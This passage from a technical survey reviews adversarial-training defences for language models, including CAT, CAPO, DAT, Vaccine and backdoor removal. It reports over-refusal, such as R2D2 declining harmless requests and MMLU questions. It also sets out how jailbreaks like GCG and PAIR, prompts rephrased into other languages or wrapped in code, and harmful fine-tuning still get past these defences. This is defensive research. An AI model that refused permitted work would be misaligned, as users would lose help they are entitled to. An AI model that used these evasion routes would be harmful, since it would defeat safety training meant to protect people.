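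where p is the probability of deleting the direction on a given pass. A second, unperturbed term trains on helpful answers to harmless requests. This is supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs. Because the direction moves as the weights change, Yu and colleagues recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. That adds about half a forward pass per step and no backward passes. By their count ReFAT costs about a tenth as much as latent adversarial training.

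These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, together with accuracy on MMLU:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction deleted | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 |

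ReFAT has a large lead only against deletion of the refusal direction, the attack it trained against. The two methods that search for their perturbations did slightly better against GCG. The results on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look much the same. PAIR's success rate fell from 69.7% to 21.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.4% to 8.8% on Gemma-7B, and deleting the refusal direction still worked on about a fifth of requests.

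Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by saying that deleting the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the direction with 99 random ones of the same length, and for the last few layers it was close to the most damaging. This is limited evidence for their claim, because random directions do much less damage than the worst one. In Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations, a random perturbation has, to first order, about one sixty-fourth of the worst-case effect. A direction with a tenth of the worst-case effect would therefore do more damage than all 99 nearly every time. The test supports the weaker claim that the direction matters a lot, and the attack results suggest that this is enough to be useful.

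Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT-trained model by getting it to answer in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they think a more varied set would help. Training against one direction protects the model less on inputs where that direction doesn't capture how the model recognizes harm.

### Later work on backdoors

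In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied the same idea of directions to backdoor removal. They estimated the direction in which a known trigger moves a model's activations, then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this stopped the backdoor but also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions behind refusal. The backdoor changed the tone of answers, so the overlap isn't confined to backdoors that switch refusal off. Their method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor, and it had the lowest average attack success among the defences they compared. They also note that existing removal methods, including BEEAR, work unevenly across models and attacks.

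Unlike targeted latent adversarial training and BEEAR, NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that requires neither knowledge of the original trigger nor a perturbation. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest.

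These results don't show how latent adversarial training behaves on larger models. Sheshadri and colleagues used only models under 10 billion parameters, and Zeng, Abbas, Yu and their colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion. There seems to be no published test of the targeted method on a much larger model, or on one of the original sleeper agents.

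## Perturbing token embeddings: continuous adversarial preference optimization

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's middle layers. A perturbation of the token embeddings is applied earlier, so it is closer to what a jailbreaker could type. But it is still not text, and training against small changes to embeddings does not necessarily protect a model from hostile prompts. Evidence up to late 2026 shows that it protects well against some kinds of prompt and poorly against others, and that it often makes models refuse harmless requests.

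### Why searching for hostile text is slow

The obvious way to train a model against jailbreaks is to generate them during training. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with R2D2, which uses GCG to generate the attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to comply. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. The gradient helps only a little, because it describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and the nearest real token may be far away. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on each candidate to find the best one. Even with five rounds per example, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to find one attack.

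Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. Write x for a harmful request, y_s for a safe answer and y_h for a harmful one. Each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

where α is the step size and x+δ means the request with a separate small vector added to each token's embedding. No token may move farther than the perturbation radius ρ, which for the 7-billion-parameter models was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes.

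Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for a full R2D2 training run and 553,000 for one with their preference method, CAPO, a ratio of 299. Their other method, CAT, needs about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. Part of the gap comes from shorter runs, since CAPO made 360 weight updates on batches of 64 and R2D2 made 2,000 on batches of 256. For a single adversarial example, the ratio is about 130.

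The min–max problem does not guarantee robustness to adversarial text, because a hostile suffix adds tokens instead of shifting the embeddings of existing ones, and swapping one word for another usually changes an embedding by far more than ρ. *MixAT* (2025) also notes that most perturbed embeddings correspond to no valid text. If training on them protects against real prompts, it does so because the model has generalized.

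### CAT and its benign data

CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, is a supervised method with no preference pairs. Its loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{CAT}} = -\tfrac12\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x+\delta) + \tfrac12\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The first two terms play the same roles as in refusal training, but under the perturbation. The third trains the model to imitate a good answer y′ to a harmless prompt x′, with no perturbation. A model that refused every prompt would do very well on the first two terms, so CAT needs the third, and the training data contained seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

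The second term also has no lower bound, because a model can always make a harmful answer even less likely. In early runs this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten each of the first two terms once it falls below a threshold.

### CAPO and the IPO loss

CAPO, or continuous adversarial preference optimization, puts the same perturbation inside a preference loss and uses no benign data. Define h as the gap between the two answers, measured against a frozen copy of the original model:

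$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

DPO would minimize −log σ(βh). CAPO instead uses identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that is less prone to overfitting:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so training can always lower it by pushing the two answers further apart. The IPO loss is lowest at a target value of h, which is 2 when β = 0.25, the value used for CAPO. The IPO loss is 4 at h = 0, zero at h = 2 and 9 at h = 5, while the DPO loss at the same points is 0.69, 0.47 and 0.25.

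Rearranging h shows that the target is for the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer, with the perturbation present, to be e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds without it. Pushing the odds beyond that point raises the loss. CAPO thus uses the reference model to limit the push towards refusal, whereas CAT leaves the push open-ended and relies on harmless examples to counteract it.

The substitution is indirect, however. CAPO trains only on harmful requests, so its loss doesn't measure how the model responds to harmless ones. The target is also relative to the original model, so it is a weak target if that model already complies with plain harmful requests. The preferred answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that", so although CAPO is a preference method in form, in these experiments it is close to refusal training.

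The reference model sees the clean prompt, as it does in the DPO version of latent adversarial training, and this matters. Suppose a perturbation lowers the odds of refusal a thousandfold in both models. If the reference model saw the perturbation too, the trained model could reach its target while its odds of refusal under the perturbation were still about 135 times lower than the original model's on the clean prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing the reference model's input made DPO training unstable.

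Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached the same design in *SecPO* while working on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. They point out that ordinary DPO ties the trained model to an undefended model's behaviour under attack, which is the behaviour the defender wants to remove. Giving the reference model the clean input instead doesn't change the direction of each pair's gradient, but it puts more weight on pairs where the injection most changes the undefended model's preference. With the same attacks in training, this change alone cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 2.4 to 4.6.

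### Robustness and usefulness in the original tests

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They attacked each model with 40 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, so each success adds 2.5 percentage points to the attack success rate. The table gives this rate for three attacks: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. PAIR uses another model to rewrite the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves human-style jailbreaks. The MT-Bench column gives a judge's rating, out of 10, of open-ended answers. The last column is the share of plainly harmless requests that the model answered.

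| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
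| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

(The paper's own results table labels the defended Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and training settings describe CAT.)

GCG and AutoDAN mostly stopped working, although training included no text attacks. PAIR was less predictable, and still broke the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B about as often as before. CAPO has the best results in the table on Phi-3-Mini, but its results cover only the two smallest models. MMLU scores fell by at most four points.

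Ablations show that the robustness gain comes mainly from the perturbation. Training Gemma with the same IPO loss but no perturbation lowered GCG's success by only 2.5 points. A single-step adversary lowered it by 62.5 points, more than the ten-step version did, but also reduced the model's ability slightly more. To first order, a one-step adversary acts as a penalty on the gradient, so this result fits the view that CAPO works by smoothing the model's response to its embeddings. The experiments included no control with a plain gradient penalty or random perturbations, either of which would have tested that view directly.

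Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first as a proxy for the second because it takes less compute to measure. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this strong gives with four data points, all of which are versions of Gemma. The result is a hopeful sign that the proxy works for GCG, but it doesn't test whether the proxy works for rewritten prompts.

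### How a missing chat template can hide over-refusal

R2D2 looks about as capable as CAT on standard benchmarks, yet it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in how researchers test such models. Safety tests include the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while tests such as MMLU usually leave it out. A model can therefore look safe because it refuses nearly everything in conversation, and look useful because it still picks the right options when the markers are absent, even though no real user gets both behaviors.

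With the template on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, CAT's version of Zephyr refused 217, and the undefended Zephyr model refused none. CAT's version of Phi-3-Mini refused 20, and CAPO's refused 2.

A related problem is that harmful requests in the training datasets are mostly blunt commands, and R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse blunt commands. It declined "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. It also answered some politely phrased harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

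Later tests with harder prompts show that embedding perturbations cause over-refusal too. *MixAT* reports results on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Undefended Zephyr-7B answered 98.8% of them, the version trained with CAT 50.8%, and the version trained with R2D2 33.6%. The CAT version still answered 97.5% of plainly harmless requests, so its over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

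Answers can also get worse without turning into refusals. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, retrained six models with CAT and had a judge compare their answers to ordinary instructions against an older reference model's. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 86% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell less, from 91% to 77%.

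### Does the protection carry over to text?

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) mostly protects models against GCG and similar searches. In Fu and Wang's experiments, it reduced GCG's success rate from 75% to 7% on Mistral-7B and from 71% to 21% on Qwen2.5-7B.

They also offer the first theory of why this might happen. Their model is a one-layer linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may change the last M examples by up to a each. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ρ, and the resulting error under attack has the bound

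$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+Ma^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\rho^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches its inputs, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger ρ makes the first term smaller, so perturbing embeddings does protect against changes to the raw input.

This explanation is only partial, because the raw inputs in the theory are continuous vectors, not tokens, so the hardest step in the argument about text is missing. The formula for the trained model also implies that if the embedding matrix stays fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero as ρ grows. The model then becomes robust by ignoring its input, much as a chat model can by refusing everything. Fu and Wang use the bound to derive an extra penalty that evens out the singular values. It raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 37% to 65%, though PAIR's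 success rate doubled to 16%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the win rate from 46% to 30%.

The protection is weakest against rewritten prompts. When *MixAT* retested the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B, GCG succeeded 5% of the time, while three attacks that rephrase the request succeeded 40% to 42.5% of the time. At least one attack worked on 70% of requests, compared with 77.5% for R2D2, so the weakness isn't specific to perturbing embeddings. The retest also reversed the original ranking on PAIR, which succeeded 42.5% of the time against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Results for a single rewriting attack evidently depend a good deal on how testers run it.

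Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that CAT's training prompts cover too narrow a range. CAT looks for the worst perturbation around each harmful request in its dataset, but the dataset has at most a few hundred requests, and a translation or past-tense version of one may lie far from all of them. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds more starting points. They give a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, and it writes prompts that could have led to that answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran CAT on those. The loss is again supervised, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary conversations.

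These are the success rates on Llama-3-8B over 100 harmful behaviours. "Best of N" tries many randomly scrambled versions of a prompt, and "Inpainting" uses prompts from a diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best of N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
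| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT brought the "any attack" rate down to 18%, against 93% for CAT, and XSTest compliance fell from 75% to 46%.

DAT's improvement over CAT is almost entirely on inpainting attacks, and DAT also uses inpainting to generate its training prompts. The harmful behaviours in the test came from a different dataset, so DAT does generalize, but more to new behaviours than to new kinds of attack. The comparison has no separate column for past-tense or translated requests, the examples that motivated the method. Its third row is more informative about perturbations. Adding them to the diffusion prompts cut the success rate of best-of-N attacks from 88% to 0% and of GCG from 20% to 8%, but raised that of inpainting from 23% to 32%. Embedding perturbations seem to protect against prompts that look like noise, and better data against prompts that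 read like ordinary language.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran DAT in October 2026 for *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* and found another gap when they tested it on harmful requests wrapped in program code. They compared it with their own method, which perturbs hidden activations instead of embeddings and gives the adversary no harmful answer to aim for. The adversary searches for 64 directions to add at layer 10 that change layer 20 strongly, in the same way across prompts, and differently from one another. Some of these directions led the model to answer in code, others to role-play or switch language. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction, through a supervised loss, and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

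The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, where lower is better, and the share of harmless but borderline requests that each model refused.

| Model | Training | GCG | Other languages | Wrapped in code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 10.0% |
| | DAT | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 27.4% |
| | target-free | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 5.6% |
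| | DAT | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 15.4% |
| | target-free | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.2% |
| | DAT | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 3.3% |
| | target-free | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 4.2% |

DAT handles translated requests well but barely helps with code. The target-free method helps with both, which suggests that the variety of perturbations matters as well as their strength. Both methods roughly double or triple how often the model refuses harmless requests. The target-free figures may overstate how well the method works, because its training data included 1,000 borderline requests from the same benchmark, though not the ones in the test. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding fixed directions explores only activations close to the model's normal ones, while real jailbreaks probably cover a wider range.

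### Adversaries that write text

The original tests of CAPO used stock refusals as the preferred answers. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied CAPO to ordinary preference data, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and it helped little. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 67.5% of the time against the original model, 58.75% after plain DPO and 53.75% after CAPO. On Llama-3-8B, CAPO raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 23%. One likely reason is that the rejected answer in such data is often only the worse of two replies, which gives the adversary a poor target. The settings may also have been a poor fit for CAPO.

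Their own method, APL, uses a second language model as the adversary. It writes eight variants of each prompt, and the one that most favours the rejected answer becomes a DPO training example for the defender. The adversary is also trained with DPO, to prefer its most effective variant to its least effective one. On Mistral-7B, APL cut GCG's success rate to 41%. It cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 56% to 11%, while CAPO cut it to 34%. But APL also reduced helpfulness more than CAPO did. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 20% to 41% with APL, compared with 29% for both CAPO and plain DPO.

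Training with perturbed embeddings protected against prompt injection no better than training on simple text attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues added ten trainable embeddings to each injected instruction and trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on the result. Across six configurations, between 2.2% and 7.0% of fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 1.8% after DPO on simple text attacks. One configuration also lowered the score on a harder version of MMLU from 47% to 26%. But fixed attacks left almost no room for improvement, and the comparison did not include adaptive attacks, which succeeded against the text-trained model 85% to 95% of the time. The results therefore show that perturbation can reduce general performance, but not that it would have failed where stronger training was needed.

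For their final model they searched for adversarial text after all, with a language model making up to 240 attempts for each training example. Together with the clean-input reference, this cut the success rates of the three adaptive attacks to between 7% and 12%, with almost no change in general ability. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, far more than CAT needs, but searching for text is now feasible for a model of this size.

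None of the papers on CAT, CAPO, DAT, target-free alignment or APL tests harmful fine-tuning. All of their attacks go through the input. The closest test is by Xhonneux and colleagues, who attacked the embeddings directly to check that their training had not merely hidden the gradients. The defended models resisted this attack better than the originals within the trained radius, but it broke all of them when the radius was unlimited.

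## Perturbing hidden activations before users fine-tune: Vaccine

Vaccine, Huang and colleagues' method, defends against harmful fine-tuning rather than hostile prompts. A company that offers fine-tuning doesn't have its customers' data when it aligns the model, so the defence has to work without it. Vaccine changes only the alignment stage, so the company does the extra computation once rather than for every customer.

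### How fine-tuning shifts activations

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B to give safe answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of film-review classification and harmful examples. They then ran the original alignment examples through the model and measured how far the output of each attention layer had moved. They call this movement harmful embedding drift, although it occurs in hidden activations, not token embeddings. Mixtures with more harmful data produced larger drift and higher loss on the alignment examples.

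One line of algebra explains why examples that are absent from the user's data shift at all. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW. Then

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W\,x$$

so the old activation Wx moves by ΔWx. The same matrix processes every input, so a change that fits the user's examples also moves the activations of the alignment examples. In deeper layers x has already shifted, and the movements can add up.

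Huang and colleagues identify drift as the cause of the broken alignment. Their evidence is that drift and alignment loss both rise during fine-tuning, drift from about step 1,000 and the loss from about step 1,500. This fits their account, but drift could also be a by-product, since any training that teaches harmful answers has to change some activations. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found a related shift in three models during instruction tuning. The direction in activation space that governs refusal turned steadily, and fastest early on. The paper suggests that this contributes to the loss of safety, but only as a guess.

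### Two passes for each training step

Vaccine trains the model to give its safe answers while an adversary shifts the activations. The loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Write e_l for the activations that leave layer l. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Run a batch of alignment examples through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at every layer.
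2. Turn these gradients into a perturbation for each layer.
3. Run the same batch again, adding each layer's perturbation to its output.
4. Update the weights with the gradient from this second run.

The perturbation at layer l is

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\big\|(\nabla_{e_1} L,\dots,\nabla_{e_L} L)\big\|}$$

The denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector, so the layers share a single radius, ρ, and those with larger gradients are perturbed more. In a three-layer model with gradients of length 2, 1 and 2, the combined length is √(4+1+4) = 3. With ρ = 2, the perturbations have lengths 1.33, 0.67 and 1.33, and their combined length is 2.

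This is the one-step solution of the min–max problem, so to first order Vaccine penalizes the gradient with respect to the activations. The formula ignores interactions between layers, although a perturbation at layer 3 changes the input to layer 10.

The simulated drift is limited in size to ρ, while real drift is not. The simulated drift is also more flexible, because the adversary can shift each example's activations in a different direction, while fine-tuning must use the same ΔW for every example.

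The second pass roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B, and takes about 0.1 GB of extra memory.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used LoRA to align the model on 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They merged the trained LoRA matrices into the model, then fine-tuned a second set of matrices on 1,000 user examples for 20 epochs. The user's task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. A moderation model checks the answers to 500 new harmful requests, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flags as unsafe.

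| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary supervised alignment | Vaccine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 |
| Average | 53.2 | 46.4 | 6.8 |

Accuracy on the user's task averaged 94.4% after ordinary alignment and 93.4% after Vaccine. Chance can easily produce a 3-point difference between two models tested on 500 requests, so the gap at 20% may not be real. But the direction is consistent, and Vaccine also lowered the harmful score when the user's task was news classification (from 52.6 to 41.6) or general instructions (from 67.8 to 54.0). It helped least with school mathematics (from 68.4 to 65.0), where fine-tuning used several times as many examples and 50 epochs.

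The harmful score measures how often a model gives harmful answers, so a model can score low without refusing. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, the Vaccine model recommended praise and treats, which counted as harmless although the model neither refused nor made much sense. A model with no safety training scored 34.2 after fine-tuning on clean user data, lower than either aligned model. Huang and colleagues explain that training on one-word film-review labels had left it unable to answer in full sentences, so it often gave one-word replies that were harmless because they were useless.

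### Resistance or a better starting point

The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before user fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data, or on data with a small harmful share, left that score about the same, while the 20% harmful mixture made it 12.8 points worse. The ordinary model has no matching score from before fine-tuning, so its score after fine-tuning on clean data is the nearest substitute.

In this experiment, Vaccine seems to resist a light attack somewhat and a heavier one not at all. Going from clean data to 5% harmful data adds 4.0 points to the ordinary model's score and only 0.4 to Vaccine's, but going from clean data to 20% adds 11.4 points to the ordinary model's score and 14.2 to Vaccine's. Most of Vaccine's average advantage is there without any attack, since it leads by 6.2 points on clean data and by 6.8 on average. Some of the lead on clean data could itself be resistance, if training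 on film reviews had made the ordinary model less safe.

The starting point also makes this a poor test of robustness, because a model that gives unsafe answers to more than two in five harmful requests has little alignment to lose. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Booster* (2024), which introduced a rival defence, later repeated the comparison on the same model and task with an enriched version of the alignment data. In these tests, both versions of the model start out almost completely safe. The table gives the models' harmful scores after fine-tuning on 1,000 user examples.

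| Harmful share | Ordinary, *Targeted Vaccine* | Vaccine, *Targeted Vaccine* | Ordinary, *Booster* | Vaccine, *Booster* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 21.9 | 12.1 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 33.7 | 28.3 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

Vaccine has no advantage on clean data but does better at every share of harmful data, so it does add some resistance. How much is unclear, because its advantage at 20% harmful data is 26 points in one paper and 6.5 in the other, even though the setups differ only in details such as the size of the LoRA matrices and the number of alignment examples.

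Vaccine's resistance also almost disappears with enough harmful examples. *Booster* varied the number of user examples while keeping the harmful share at 10%. At 500 examples, the ordinary model scored 13.6 and the Vaccine model 4.5. At 1,500, the scores were 63.9 and 53.6. At 2,500, which included 250 harmful examples, the two models were about equally harmful, with scores of 75.3 and 73.8.

A higher learning rate has the same effect. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with Vaccine, tested Vaccine with a fine-tuning learning rate ten times as high. Vaccine did better than ordinary alignment on clean data, scoring 44.8 against 52.3, but slightly worse at every harmful share from 5% to 50%. With only 100 user examples, 20 of them harmful, the scores reached 66.4 for Vaccine and 65.5 for ordinary alignment. An attacker who submits data to a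 fine-tuning service may not control the learning rate, but the company has a reason to raise it, since *Antidote* reports that some tasks need a high rate for good accuracy. Zloczower and colleagues later found that longer fine-tuning also eroded Vaccine's protection.

### Random noise and larger radii

Huang and colleagues also compared the gradient-based perturbation with random Gaussian noise. The table shows the harmful score and accuracy on the film-review task after fine-tuning on user data. The task has two labels, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

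| Perturbation during alignment | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, variance 0.001 | 56.4 | 93.8% |
| Random, variance 0.005 | 56.0 | 73.8% |
| Random, variance 0.01 | 53.6 | 69.6% |
| Random, variance 0.1 | 37.2 | 56.4% |
| Random, variance 1 | 16.6 | 46.6% |
| Gradient-based, ρ = 1 | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| Gradient-based, ρ = 2 | 49.0 | 93.6% |
| Gradient-based, ρ = 5 | 46.2 | 92.8% |
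| Gradient-based, ρ = 10 | 44.2 | 89.0% |

Strong noise gives the lowest harmful scores, but only because it ruins the model. At accuracies around 94%, the gradient-based perturbation gives a harmful score of 49.0, compared with 56.4 for noise. This is decent evidence that the type of perturbation matters.

The description doesn't make clear whether the noise was added to the weights or the activations. If it was added to all the activations, it was larger than the gradient-based perturbation that outperformed it. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token in each of 32 layers, so noise with variance 0.001 would have a total length of about 11 for a single token, compared with 2 for the gradient-based perturbation with ρ = 2. This agrees with the first-order explanation of why random perturbations are weak. The experiment has no control with a plain gradient penalty, which might have worked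 as well as the adversarial perturbation.

Results from a variant of Vaccine that perturbs activations less often give reason for caution about all these numbers. In a separate comparison, ordinary alignment scored 59.2 and Vaccine 50.4. When Huang and colleagues perturbed the activations only at every 100th step, the score was 51.0, with almost no extra training time. At every 10,000th step, it was still 53.2. Alignment in the standard setup takes about 20,000 steps, so that run would have had only about two perturbed steps. Two steps seem very unlikely to provide two thirds of the benefit. More likely, scores differ by several points between runs for unrelated reasons, and the main results have no error bars to show how much.

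A larger radius ρ lowers both the harmful score and accuracy on the user's task. As ρ rose from 0.01 to 10, the score fell from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. Nearly all of the improvement in the harmful score came above ρ = 1. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that a badly chosen radius can make the defence fail. Akram and colleagues, who combined Vaccine with Booster, also saw less flagged content at larger radii, though they tested only ten prompts.

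The loss on the alignment examples shows the effect of the radius more clearly. With ρ = 0.01, user fine-tuning raised this loss from 0.0040 to 0.0437, about elevenfold. With ρ = 10, it rose from 0.0077 to 0.0089. Vaccine therefore keeps the model's behaviour on the alignment data stable while the weights change, as intended. But the model with ρ = 10 gave unsafe answers to 44% of new harmful requests. The limiting factor in this experiment was how well the safe behaviour generalized beyond the 2,000 training requests, and preventing drift on those requests doesn't improve that generalization.

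### Perturbing only some layers

Liu and colleagues tested whether Vaccine needs to perturb every layer. When 10% of the user data was harmful, perturbing about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6, compared with 23.8 for perturbing all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that gradient size could be used to choose layers without trying every combination.

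Their method, T-Vaccine, needs a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers, 200 in the main experiments. Every 200 steps it computes the gradient g_l of the loss on such examples with respect to each layer's activations, and gives layer l the probability

$$p_l = \frac{\|g_l\|}{\sum_k \|g_k\|}$$

At each step it draws eight layers with these probabilities, perturbs and trains only those, and freezes the rest. The perturbation still comes from the supervised loss on safe answers, as in Vaccine, and the harmful examples only affect which layers receive it.

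As the harmful share of the fine-tuning data varied from 0% to 40%, the harmful score averaged 39.5 for ordinary alignment, 28.0 for Vaccine and 19.8 for T-Vaccine. T-Vaccine also reduced peak memory from Vaccine's 34 GB to 23 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Accuracy on the user's task was about 92% for both defences, against 94.4% for ordinary alignment. The benefit depends on the model. T-Vaccine lowered Gemma-2-2B's harmful score from 68.3 to 25.6, but Qwen2-7B scored between 2.4 and 2.7 with all three kinds of alignment, so the attack barely worked on it even without a defence.

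T-Vaccine also freezes the layers it doesn't perturb, so some of its gain may come from freezing, although the comparison over the first 20 layers suggests that the location of the perturbation matters. The effect of the perturbation radius ρ is also erratic. As ρ rose from 3 to 6, the harmful score went from 15.0 to 19.8, then to 10.6, then to 16.6. These swings are as large as the difference between T-Vaccine and Vaccine at 10% harmful data, so the average over five shares of harmful data is better evidence than any single setting.

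It is also unclear why the late layers should matter so little. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning disturbs the internal structure behind refusal most in the middle-to-late layers, and *Anchoring Refusal Direction* saw strong drift in the layers closest to the output. These findings are compatible with T-Vaccine if late activations shift mainly because earlier layers pass on shifted inputs, since stabilizing the earlier layers would then protect the later ones too. Neither paper tests this explanation. *TamperBench* later included T-Vaccine in a wider set of tampering attacks.

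### Protecting the examples that models forget first

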